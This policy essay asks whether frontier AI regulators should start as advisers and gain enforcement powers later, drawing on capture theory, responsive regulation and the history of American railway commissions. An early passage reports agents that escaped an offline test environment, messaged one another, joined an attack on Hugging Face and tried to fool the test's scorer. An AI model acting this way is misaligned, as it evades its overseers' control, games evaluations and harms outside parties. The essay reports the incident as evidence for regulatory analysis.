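# Should frontier AI regulators start as advisers and gain enforcement powers later?

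## Advisory and enforcement powers, and the order in which a regulator gets them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, help with research and hold a conversation on almost any subject. A handful of well-funded developers build them. Peter Wills, who writes on regulation for the policy institute GovAI, gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, uses a definition that covers models able to "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a model can drop out of the category when better ones arrive.

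Governments that set up a body to oversee frontier AI developers have to decide what it may do and when. They can let it test and advise for some years and add legal powers later, or grant those powers at the outset.

Their reasons for wanting oversight include the fear that such models could help people mount biological or cyber attacks, or could escape their developers' control. Some models did escape in July 2026. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed a security breach, and a few days later OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*. The models were running as agents, meaning programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI said its staff had been testing the models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to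 have no internet connection, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another were trading messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Much of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use, which a rule that applies only when a product goes on sale would not have covered.

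### The ladder of powers

Regulators' powers can be ordered from mild to drastic. In the table below, officials at an imaginary public body are worried about one developer's model, which is very good at breaking into computers.

| Power | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Advice | Officials tell a minister, in private, what the model can do. |
| Publication | Officials put the same finding on a public website, with the developer's name on it. |
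| Voluntary testing | The developer lends officials the model before release. It is free to refuse. |
| Compulsory information | The developer must hand over its own test results and report serious incidents. |
| Inspection | Officials enter the developer's offices, question its engineers and run their own tests. |
| Corrective orders | Officials order the developer to repair a weak safeguard by a certain date. |
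| Penalties | A developer that hid an incident pays a fine. |
| Licensing | Nobody may release such a model without a licence, and officials can refuse or withdraw it. |
| Emergency orders | Officials order the developer to shut the model down tonight, because the danger is serious and imminent. |

A body that can only advise, publish and run voluntary tests is an advisory body, because nobody has to do what it recommends. Compulsory information and inspection are information powers. Everything from corrective orders onwards is an enforcement power.

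Regulators often hold powers from several stages at once. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* describes how bank supervisors read a bank's internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at all levels, look at new products before they reach the market and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. Stages can also be skipped. American federal policy is, on paper, at the stage of voluntary testing. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed in June, developers can give officials access to models with advanced hacking ability for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Officials finished the detailed framework for this in August, but according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026),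 the White House did not release it to the public, so outsiders cannot read the terms of the testing.

A regulator's powers can range from giving advice to shutting companies down. A good deal of the debate in Washington in the autumn of 2026 concerned powers between those two, especially what developers must reveal and who gets to check it. Audits are the clearest case, because both sides wanted independent audits but disagreed about whether developers could refuse them. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, had joined 19 other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders calling for compulsory independent audits.

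Other proposals from the same months would involve a similar level of regulatory power. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, described a House measure that would require developers of advanced AI to be more open about their work, report incidents and accept outside audits. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

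Congress is also considering stronger powers, more so since December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, all of which would let the government block dangerous models.

The ladder ranks legal powers, which are an imperfect guide to what a developer can get away with, because a body with very little formal power may still have a lot in practice. The June order rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing. Yet Hashim and colleagues say that a bill requiring official approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the US has something close to de facto licensing, in which no law requires approval but developers cannot safely release a model without it.

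### Capacity and capture

Arguments about the order of powers depend partly on capacity, meaning the staff, skills, money and information a regulator needs to judge and act well, and enough legal experience to write orders that survive a court challenge. Wills puts most weight on technical expertise, and therefore on hiring, which is difficult because governments are often unwilling to match AI companies' pay. He thinks public service and real decision-making authority can partly make up for lower pay. If he is right that authority attracts recruits, a purely advisory body would be at a disadvantage because it has less authority to offer.

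The Hugging Face investigation gives some idea of how much capacity an investigation takes. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises, with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agents at work to go through. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits and still had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The result was a preliminary account of one incident at one company, covering about a week of activity. METR, the evaluation group where Wijk and Cotra work, has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents and, according to The Decoder, acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months.

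In a study of US AI policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues describe regulatory capture as industry co-opting regulation so that private welfare comes before public welfare. Capture can be as crude as bribery, but Wills is more concerned with a weak form, in which supervisors become too deferential to the companies they oversee. He thinks the risk is greatest where those companies can offer much higher salaries than the regulator.

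The METR investigators had no legal right of access to OpenAI. The company invited them, set the range of dates they could examine, and could redact non-public information from what they published. They took no payment, and they praise OpenAI for sharing data freely. But they also write that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and nothing in their account suggests that the findings were wrong. METR is a private group, but a regulator that relies on voluntary access is in much the same position. A legal right to enter and demand documents would at least remove the fear of losing the next invitation.

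Political pressure and capture by industry are different threats to a regulator's independence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the US Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), were reporting informally to a White House office in November 2026. That might make CAISSI less independent without making it any friendlier to AI companies. Fixed terms of office or a separate budget might solve this problem, but legal powers over developers would not.

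### Three possible orders

Staged powers means that a regulator gains stronger powers over time. Legislators can arrange the stages in two different ways, or skip them.

In the loosest arrangement, the government creates a body that tests and recommends, and a future legislature decides whether to give it enforcement powers. British policy has followed this course so far. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, a report from Oxford's Martin School, proposes turning the country's AI institute into an arm's-length body, which would operate at some distance from ministers, and keeping it in a scientific role. Lawmakers would still decide whether a new or an existing regulator should regulate developers directly. Waiting lets them see what the institute learns first, but no one is obliged to pass the later law, and by then developers will have had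 years to organise against it.

Legislators can instead schedule the powers in the first law, so that the regulator still starts small but everyone knows which powers it will gain and what will trigger them. The trigger can be a date, an event or a measured threshold. The SAFE AI Act, one of the proposals now before Congress, uses dates. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. The most drastic power would therefore come first. This makes some sense because a halting order needs no rulebook, though it does need someone who can recognise an emergency. Hashim and colleagues support the bill but consider the 18-month delay its biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

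Unlike a date, a threshold takes account of how the technology develops, provided that it measures the right thing. Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. Caputo pointed out in early 2025 that developers were making models more capable by having them reason for longer before they answer, and that a count of training arithmetic may not capture these gains. The European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities, which helps, but somebody then has to make the judgment that the number was supposed to replace. Event triggers avoid the measurement problem, but the event is usually the harm that the power was meant to prevent.

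The remaining option is to give a regulator full powers at once. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes to set up AI safety institutes as independent national regulators that would license frontier developers and oversee their models before, during and after development. Even this would follow an advisory stage in Britain and the United States, since both already have institutes that test models. The two countries still have to decide how much longer to wait before adding powers, and whether to write the next step into law now.

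It also matters whether a regulator lacks a power or has it but chooses not to use it. Wills favours supervision, in which officials have continuing access to a firm's private information and discretion over how to respond. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above some threshold of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would begin gently, by spreading good safety practices from one company to another. If serious risks appeared later, they could delay releases, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke licences. In its early years the regulator might look like an advisory body from outside, but developers would know that it could enforce its suggestions.

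### Who wants what

In the American debate, the White House is the main proponent of keeping testing voluntary for now. Its June order sets no date or event after which testing would become compulsory, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the September accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Wills argues for supervision backed by reserve powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories of the September letter want the government to set binding standards now.

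Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about regulators' capacity. Voluntary testing gives officials a chance to learn, but only for as long as developers cooperate. Supervision depends on officials who are good enough to be trusted with wide discretion, and Wills admits that they will be hard to hire. The September signatories, who support binding standards, complain that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what frontier models can do. That is a strong argument for compulsory audits but a weaker one for writing detailed safety standards straight away, because whoever writes the standards needs that insight first.

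## Why starting as an adviser might build capacity or invite capture

People who favour an advisory start say it lets officials learn, at little risk, what they need to know to write good standards. Developers talk more openly to officials who cannot punish them, so the officials hear about embarrassing test results and near misses. After a few years the staff know enough to write rules that fit the technology. Their mistakes in the meantime do little harm, because developers can ignore bad recommendations, unlike bad rules. If the advice proves good, the body gains a reputation for competence, and legislators become more willing to give it enforcement powers.

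Opponents expect the advisory years to make strong regulation harder. Officials who see only what developers choose to show them have to stay on good terms with those developers, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI. Staff who work with developers every day come to share their idea of what is dangerous and what is reasonable. The public sees that a body exists and stops asking for a stronger one. The railway lawyer Richard Olney saw this use for America's weak railway commission in an 1892 letter. Meanwhile, the developers grow richer and harder to restrain.

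### Control is easiest before anyone knows what to control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the underlying problem in 1980. In a technology's early stages, he wrote, people can still control it, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and complain that scholars cite it far more than they engage with the rest of his work.

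Collingridge's work offers support to both sides. His point that a technology is poorly understood early on favours a body that studies it before anyone regulates it. But he also argued that control gets harder over time, which counts against waiting, since an advisory body does nothing to prevent this while it learns. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, control gets harder because constituencies form around a technology and want it to continue. For frontier AI, these might include investors in data centres and every business that has rebuilt its work around the models.

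Past technologies suggest that the dilemma is less absolute than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of cars, which industrial countries began to clean up only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. Advocates of pollution control often lost early disputes and won later ones. It helped that scientists understood how the pollutants did their damage even when the machines were new. The environment also had to be resilient enough to withstand the delay. Nuclear power and aviation were harder to analyse, but a small number of competent organisations ran the nuclear plants, aircraft designs were highly standardised, and engineers could build in several layers of protection.

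Frontier AI does not fit this history neatly. The article counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, which fairly describes a model that can do almost anything a person can do on a computer. But Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that because there are few developers, their work is relatively visible to the law without a massive increase in government capacity. That weakens one argument for waiting to give regulators enforcement powers.

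Ball also argues for caution with early rules, because a legal threshold that covers only the leading models today will cover many more as the technology advances, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He would regulate the company and its practices as a whole, because individual models change too quickly.

Collingridge advised keeping options open and favouring decisions that people can correct later. Starting with an advisory regulator fits this advice legally, since a legislature can add powers at any time. But he also wanted the technology to stay correctable. Genus and Stirling explain that he thought society could change course more easily with many small units of production than with a few huge ones that have specialised, expensive infrastructure. If a country's regulator only advises for five years while the economy comes to depend on three or four developers,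 the country will have fewer practical options, even though its legislature can still add powers.

### Why friendly officials may still need a threat

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1992) provides good evidence on whether firms speak more freely to officials who cannot punish them, but the evidence supports only half of that claim. Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and watching inspectors at work in places such as coal mines and nursing homes. Friendly inspectors learned far more than those who acted like tough law enforcers. A coal mine's safety director might take a friendly inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point out the files that proved it.

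However, these informants expected the inspector to be able to act. The safety directors wanted someone to insist on the repair, because then head office would pay. Others talked partly because they feared punishment and thought cooperating was the best way to avoid it. As Ayres and Braithwaite point out, that gives nobody a reason to cooperate with an agency that never punishes. The evidence therefore favours a friendly manner, which a regulator with strong powers can also adopt. An advisory body may still hear things that a firm's lawyers would keep from an enforcer, but it loses the employees who talk because they want somebody to overrule their boss.

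Ayres and Braithwaite start by observing that firms, and the people in them, have mixed motives. They cite Chester Bowles, who concluded from his time at the US Office of Price Administration in the Second World War that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably comply too, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5 percent was credible. These are one official's impressions, and the exact figures deserve much less weight than the reasoning. If officials use only persuasion, the cheats profit and the honest firms feel like fools. Officials who go straight to punishment insult people who were trying to do the right thing, spend their own time in court, and teach the industry to hunt for loopholes.

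The book's answer is tit for tat, a strategy from game theory. Officials cooperate with a firm until it cheats, then get tough, and forgive it when it reforms. They do this with an *enforcement pyramid*, a series of sanctions that become harsher and rarer towards the top. Officials do most of their work at the base, where they try to persuade firms to comply. If that fails, they send a warning letter, and then they can seek fines, criminal prosecution, a temporary suspension of the firm's licence, and finally its permanent loss. Most firms comply at the persuasion stage because they know they could eventually lose their licence.

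A regulator needs the moderate penalties in the middle of the pyramid as much as the severe ones at the top. An agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station knows this. The Commerce Department would be in a similar position during the SAFE AI Act's first 18 months. Its halting orders might stop an obvious catastrophe, but they would be little use against a developer that was three weeks late with its test results.

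Graded sanctions also discourage delay. Firms often gain by bargaining over a rule even when obeying it would be worthwhile, because they postpone the cost of compliance and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that firms stop gaining from delay if penalties and inspections increase while they stall. In an industry that releases new models every few months, a year's delay may make the original dispute irrelevant.

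Some evidence for the pyramid comes from a study in which Braithwaite and his colleagues sorted 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law. One group had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, and the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could shut broadcasters down, yet both relied on quiet pressure. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns". They admit that the data cannot show whether these regulators achieved their goals, so the agencies' restraint is consistent with the theory but could also have been timidity.

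Braithwaite's nursing home research is somewhat more encouraging for advisers. Where the authorities never prosecuted, profit-making homes still quite often agreed to costly improvements. Managers told him they did so because they agreed with the inspector or because it was the law. An advisory body can persuade managers to agree with it, but it can't appeal to a legal requirement until a legislature has created one.

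The book also argues that regulators have to rely heavily on persuasion, whatever powers they hold, where technology changes so fast that detailed rules go out of date. This applies directly to AI.

### When breaking the rule pays

A simple calculation shows what the threat contributes. Imagine that the law requires a developer to do safety work costing 20 million dollars. If the developer skips it, there is a 0.3 probability that officials find out and impose a penalty of 50 million. The expected penalty is the probability multiplied by the cost:

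$$0.3 \times 50 = 15 \text{ million}$$

A developer that cares only about money will break the rule, because doing so saves it 5 million on average. Officials could change this by raising the chance of detection above 0.4, where the expected penalty reaches 20 million. Legislators could instead raise the penalty above about 67 million, which is 20 million divided by 0.3. The table shows other possibilities, all with invented numbers.

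| What changes | Expected penalty (millions) | Cost of complying (millions) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 20 | Break the rule |
| Officials get better at detecting violations | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | 20 | Comply |
| Legislators raise the penalty | 0.3 × 80 = 24 | 20 | Comply |
| Officials find a cheaper way to do the safety work | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 12 | Comply |
| The penalty is higher, but officials impose it on only half the firms they catch | 0.3 × 0.5 × 80 = 12 | 20 | Break the rule |
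| Officials can only advise | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 20 | Break the rule |

Years of advisory work could plausibly make a regulator better at detecting violations and make compliance cheaper. But the expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty, so better detection doesn't raise it while the penalty is zero. Large fines don't raise it either if the regulator can't detect violations. Expertise and powers are each worth little without the other, which seems to me the central difficulty with building them one after the other.

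The expected cost of cheating is above zero if the adviser can publish what it finds. If exposure would cost the developer 20 million in lost customers, the expected cost rises to 6 million. Executives may also fear bad publicity more than the financial loss would justify. Ayres and Braithwaite describe interviews with managers at large companies that had been through public scandals. The managers valued their reputation for its own sake, even when the scandal had done little financial damage.

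Real managers do not closely follow the expected utility calculation. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai asked 410 heads of Australian nursing homes how likely they thought detection and punishment were and how severe the punishment would be, then compared their answers with the homes' compliance. The perceived chance of detection had some of the expected effect, but the perceived likelihood and severity of punishment had none. This is mildly encouraging for a body whose main skill is finding things out. However, the homes were small, averaging about 40 employees, and already had to meet legal standards.

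### How an industry wins over its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in 1971. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that governments have a power to coerce that no company has, and industries try to obtain the use of it. In return, they offer campaign money, jobs and votes. They want protection from competitors more than subsidies, which new entrants would usually share. Ordinary voters have little reason to follow the details, so the industry often wins.

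Stigler's theory counts against the view that advisory bodies invite capture, because a body that cannot coerce anyone has little to offer companies. Under his theory, the danger should grow when the body gains the power to license, because established developers could then use licences to keep out newcomers.

But his evidence was thin, coming mainly from truck weight limits and occupational licences in American states. Carrigan and Coglianese cite a 2013 argument by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that lenient truck limits in states with few people may have served the public, because those states have longer rail routes and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. Carpenter warns more generally that a rule can suit an industry without being the result of capture. The United States also deregulated airlines and trucking in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which is hard to explain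 if regulation exists to protect the firms it covers.

Other theories put more weight on time. Bernstein (1955), in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, devoted a chapter to the "life cycle" of regulatory commissions, the idea that they drift towards the industry as they age. Weingast (1978) tested this against a model in which producers dominate an agency when voters lose interest in the issue, and a captured agency can revive when voters start to care again. If he is right, the time to pass a law is while the public is paying attention, and an advisory body that calms the public may use up that time.

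Two other kinds of capture can occur even when a regulator has no coercive power. Wendy Wagner describes information capture, in which well-resourced firms can gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than officials can digest. James Kwak describes cultural capture, in which regulators come to identify with an industry, move in its social circles or defer to its status, as he thinks happened in finance. An advisory body is fully exposed to both because its job is to absorb technical information from high-status people in the industry. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel suggests that only people close to frontier development may be able to anticipate its new risks, but warns that leaving this knowledge to private firms invites informational capture. Keeping officials away from developers would therefore prevent cultural capture but make informational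 capture worse.

The prospect of industry jobs can also lead to capture. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, note that a bribe requires an agreement, which investigators can uncover, whereas an official who hopes for an industry job only has to notice how the industry treated earlier officials. Banning officials from moving to industry has costs too, and the evidence that such moves corrupt decisions is mixed. In *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), Makkai and Braithwaite studied Australian nursing home inspectors and distinguished three things that people lump together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with firms' particular problems, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry held less tough attitudes, and those who hoped to work in it later were more likely to identify or sympathise with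 it. But these attitudes and career histories explained very little of how toughly inspectors enforced the rules.

The same study found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. If the same happens at an AI institute that starts as an adviser, the people most willing to use enforcement powers may have left before it gets them.

### Capture in AI policy so far

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Most did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. They were more concerned about weak rules or none than about strict rules that shut out competitors, which makes Stigler's version of capture look less relevant. Experts in 15 interviews mentioned agenda-setting, in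 which companies shape which problems officials think about. Experts in nine mentioned companies managing information, usually by withholding it, and in only one did they mention companies flooding officials with too much. Nobody described regulators identifying with the AI industry, as Kwak had described in finance, but few AI regulators existed then.

One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that adding technical staff to congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Companies sometimes fund such posts. Staff who oppose a proposal may have learned that it would not work, or they may have absorbed their funders' view, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. The same problem makes it hard to judge whether an advisory body has built capacity or been captured.

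*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of capture in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses supplied less evidence than those from other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm officials with studies. It reveals little about private meetings or access to unreleased models, where developers have something that nobody else can supply.

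Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles published around the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Among the most common was the argument that regulation stifles innovation, which a company can make sincerely and sometimes correctly. The count shows that companies and their allies try hard to influence policy, but a tally of news reports cannot establish that their influence produced policies that harm the public, which Wei and colleagues' definition of capture requires.

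### Six questions for comparing regulators

The history of an agency that gained powers in stages, or never gained them, can help to separate learning from capture if one asks the same things each time:

1. What powers did the agency have at each stage, and did it use them? An unused power may be a quiet threat or a dead letter.
2. How many staff and how much money did it have, and could it hire people who understood the industry?
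3. What information could it get, and could a firm refuse to hand it over?
4. How far did it depend on the industry for access, staff or funds, and how far on politicians for its budget and survival?
5. What triggered the next power? A disaster, a court defeat, a date in the law and a record of good advice would each suggest a different lesson about whether reputation earns authority.
6. How long did the next power take to arrive, and how much had the industry grown or changed by then?

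## American railways: a weak commission that gained power after nineteen years

Railways were the first American industry regulated by state commissions and then by a federal one. The historian Thomas McCraw explains in *Adams and the Sunshine Commission* that in the 1860s they employed many times as many people as the federal government, which had about 50,000 civilian staff. In the five years after 1868, companies laid nearly 30,000 miles of new track. Farmers and merchants complained that railways overcharged them and gave favoured customers better rates, and a town with only one line could not take its business elsewhere.

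### The Massachusetts board

Massachusetts set up a Board of Railroad Commissioners in 1869, largely because Charles Francis Adams Jr. had campaigned for one. After failing to attract clients as a lawyer, Adams had set out to become an expert on railways and win a public post. He got one of the board's three seats and kept it for ten years. McCraw considered him "the first modern regulator", according to American Heritage's *Men Who Made the Rules* (2026).

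The commissioners could inspect railways, investigate accidents, hear complaints and recommend changes, including lower rates. If a company kept breaking the law, they could report it to the state's attorney general. They could not issue orders themselves, but companies had to give them any information they requested about the railways' condition and management, including contracts and rates. In this respect the board was stronger than an AI testing body that relies on companies to invite it in.

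Adams relied on public argument. He compared the board to a lens that would focus scattered public opinion on a particular abuse. American Heritage's *The Regulatory Agencies* (1977) calls this "regulation by publication" but notes that the state legislature usually passed the laws the board recommended. Railways therefore had some reason to take a well-argued report seriously.

The method seems to have worked best on safety. In the board's early years, an accident at Revere on the Eastern Railroad killed 31 people and injured at least 60. The state's railways scarcely used the telegraph at the time and had not tried brakes that a driver could work from the locomotive, according to Crafts's *State Railroad Commissions*, an admiring history that a railway trade paper published in 1883. The commissioners investigated and pressed every company to adopt both. They also recommended the block system,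 which keeps trains apart by allowing only one at a time onto each stretch of track. The Eastern Railroad got new managers, who adopted all the board's improvements. Other companies moved more slowly, though Crafts thinks the board hastened many of the changes. Injured passengers' claims for damages probably helped too, since managers had learned from them how much an accident could cost.

Publicity did less to lower rates. When the board urged all the railways to revise their charges, only a few cut them, and only to some extent. One general manager replied that he had not thought the commissioners seriously meant to advise experienced managers about their duties. Others said their rates barely covered expenses and a fair dividend. The commissioners could not check this, because each company kept its accounts in its own way and the annual returns were useless for comparison.

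The board proposed two remedies. From 1871 to 1873 it urged the state to take over one railway, the Fitchburg, and run it at low rates to force other companies to follow. The legislature thought this too large and costly an experiment. The board also asked for uniform accounts, and in 1876 the legislature gave it complete control over how railways kept their books. The companies' own accountants helped design the system. This is decent evidence that an advisory body can identify a power it lacks and persuade legislators to grant it, although this power took seven years to arrive and only let the board gather information.

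Massachusetts also had advantages that other states lacked. Its government had reserved the right to control railways when it granted their charters, so nobody seriously disputed its authority. In the Midwest, state commissions tried to impose maximum rates, and the railways defied them until the Supreme Court upheld the states' power in *Munn v. Illinois* in 1877. Adams doubted that a board like his could have achieved much there before the courts had settled whether states could control the railways. After the ruling, Iowa replaced its harsher law with a commission on the Massachusetts model, so its advisory body came after the fight over coercion.

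The evidence on whether the railways captured the Massachusetts board is mixed. Crafts praises the board as a "buffer" between the railways and an angry public, and reports that it saved the companies from a good deal of unwise legislation, which a critic could describe as capture. Adams also became president of the Union Pacific Railroad in 1884, five years after he left the board. Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a libertarian history, argues that railways welcomed the state commissions and tried to use them to form cartels. But Crafts recalls that most of the companies were distrustful in 1869, and that the more prudent managers accepted a mild law because they feared a stricter one. The commissioners also spent three years trying to set up a state-owned competitor, which a captured board would be unlikely to do.

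### A federal commission that could not set rates

State commissions could do little about trains that crossed state borders. In January 1886 the Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce recommended a national commission and, much as Adams might have, called publicity the best remedy for unjust discrimination between customers. Later that year the Supreme Court struck down state attempts to regulate interstate traffic. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887, whose five members the president appointed for six-year terms.

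The new law required railways to publish their rates and keep them "reasonable and just". It also restricted the common practice of charging more for a short journey than for a longer one. The ICC could hear complaints and rule that a rate was unreasonable, but its rulings were not legally binding. If a railway ignored one, the ICC had to ask a federal court to order compliance.

At first the ICC also struggled to use the information it received. Railways sent it so many of their agreements with one another that officials could only acknowledge, classify and index them. Nobody had begun to check systematically whether the agreements obeyed the new law, partly because the commissioners did not want to exceed their budget.

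The ICC's most damaging defeat came in May 1897, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company*, known as the Maximum Freight Rate case. The Court held that Congress had never given the Commission power to prescribe rates. It also barred the Commission from setting rates indirectly by deciding what rate would have been reasonable in the past and then asking a court to impose it for the future.

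If a railway charged a dollar to carry a barrel of flour and the commissioners thought 80 cents was fair, they could condemn the dollar rate, but they could not make the railway charge 80 cents from then on. The railway could try 95 cents and wait for another complaint.

That November, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated its view in *ICC v. Alabama Midland Railway Co.* Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, writing that the Commission no longer had authority "to do anything of an effective character". The ICC won just one appeal in the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906, according to an encyclopedia entry on the two cases, *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*.

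These defeats make the ICC an imperfect example of an advisory start. Congress meant to regulate railways in 1887, but it ended up with something closer to an adviser because it did not spell out the power to set rates. A legislature that wants a regulator to have a power later can at least avoid this mistake by defining that power exactly.

### Olney's advice

On 28 December 1892, the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote to Charles Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad, who wanted to get rid of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney became US attorney general within three months. The New York Review of Books printed a long extract from the letter in 1973 but dated it 1894.

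Olney wrote that an attempt to abolish the Commission would probably fail, and that if the railways attacked it as useless, Congress might respond by "giving it the power that it now lacks". He also argued that the Commission was useful to the railways. The courts had already limited its functions, so it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected it to adopt the railways' point of view more and more as it grew older, and to shield them from hasty and hostile laws. He concluded that the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission but to utilize it".

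The letter is a clever lawyer's forecast, and it also shows that at least one railway president disliked the Commission enough to want it abolished. It does not prove that the railways had captured the ICC, though people often quote it as proof. The first part of the forecast held up poorly, because a weak commission did not satisfy the public for long and Congress gave it the missing power in 1906. Olney's warning about what would happen if people noticed the Commission's uselessness was more accurate. His prediction about how the Commission would change with age also looks better, but it took almost thirty years to come true, and by then the Commission was no longer weak.

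### Congress supplies the missing powers

The Elkins Act of 1903 let the authorities seek heavy fines from railways that gave rebates (secret refunds) to favoured customers, and from customers who accepted them. The ban protected small shippers, but it may also have suited railways that wanted to stop competitors undercutting them.

The Hepburn Act of June 1906 let the ICC set maximum rates, and a railway that objected had to comply while it fought the case. Previously, delay had favoured the railway because it did not have to change anything until the Commission won in court. The Act also gave the Commission access to the companies' financial records and standardised their bookkeeping, thirty years after Massachusetts had done the same.

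The Hepburn Act passed more because of political pressure than because of any reputation the ICC had earned as an adviser. Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC*, credits its passage to farmers and shippers (businesses that sent goods by rail), with vigorous support from President Theodore Roosevelt. The Act came nineteen years after Congress created the Commission and nine years after the Supreme Court explained which power the Commission lacked. The same lag in frontier AI would cover many generations of models.

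Congress soon gave the Commission more powers through laws including the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910, a 1911 law on inspecting locomotive boilers and a 1913 law on valuing railway property. Judges also became more respectful of the Commission. Huntington cites five Supreme Court decisions that hampered it between 1892 and 1897, and a run of favourable ones from 1910 onwards. He considers the decade after the Hepburn Act the peak of the Commission's power and prestige during the period when it still depended on public support.

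### When the railways won the Commission over

Samuel Huntington wrote "The Marasmus of the ICC" to explain why the ICC was in decline by 1952 ("marasmus" is a medical term for wasting away). He thought an agency survives by keeping more political supporters than opponents, so he traced who had supported the ICC. The table combines his account with the powers the ICC held.

| Period | What the ICC could do | Its main supporters |
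|---|---|---|
| 1887 to 1906 | Condemn a rate, then ask a court to enforce the ruling | Farmers and shippers |
| 1906 to the First World War | Set maximum rates that applied during an appeal | Farmers, shippers, the wider public and presidents |
| 1920 to the Second World War | Also set minimum rates and control new lines, closures and the issue of railway shares | Railway managers |

According to Huntington, the change came after the First World War. The Commission had ended the worst discrimination, so shippers lost interest in it. Farmers lost influence as people moved to the cities, and Presidents Harding and Coolidge were much less keen than Roosevelt to restrain business. The railways had also decided to accept regulation and get along with the regulators. Olney had recommended this while the Commission was still weak, but it took vigorous regulation to persuade them.

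The best evidence of capture comes from the 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. In 1932 the ICC acknowledged that there was "substantially no demand" for regulation to protect shippers from excessive trucking charges. The demand came chiefly from the railways, which wanted officials to set minimum charges so that trucks could not undercut them. The ICC endorsed regulation anyway. Railway representatives helped to draft the Motor Carrier Act of 1935, which the main farm organisations and most industrial shippers opposed. This is the kind of capture that Stigler described, and it required a commission with real power over prices.

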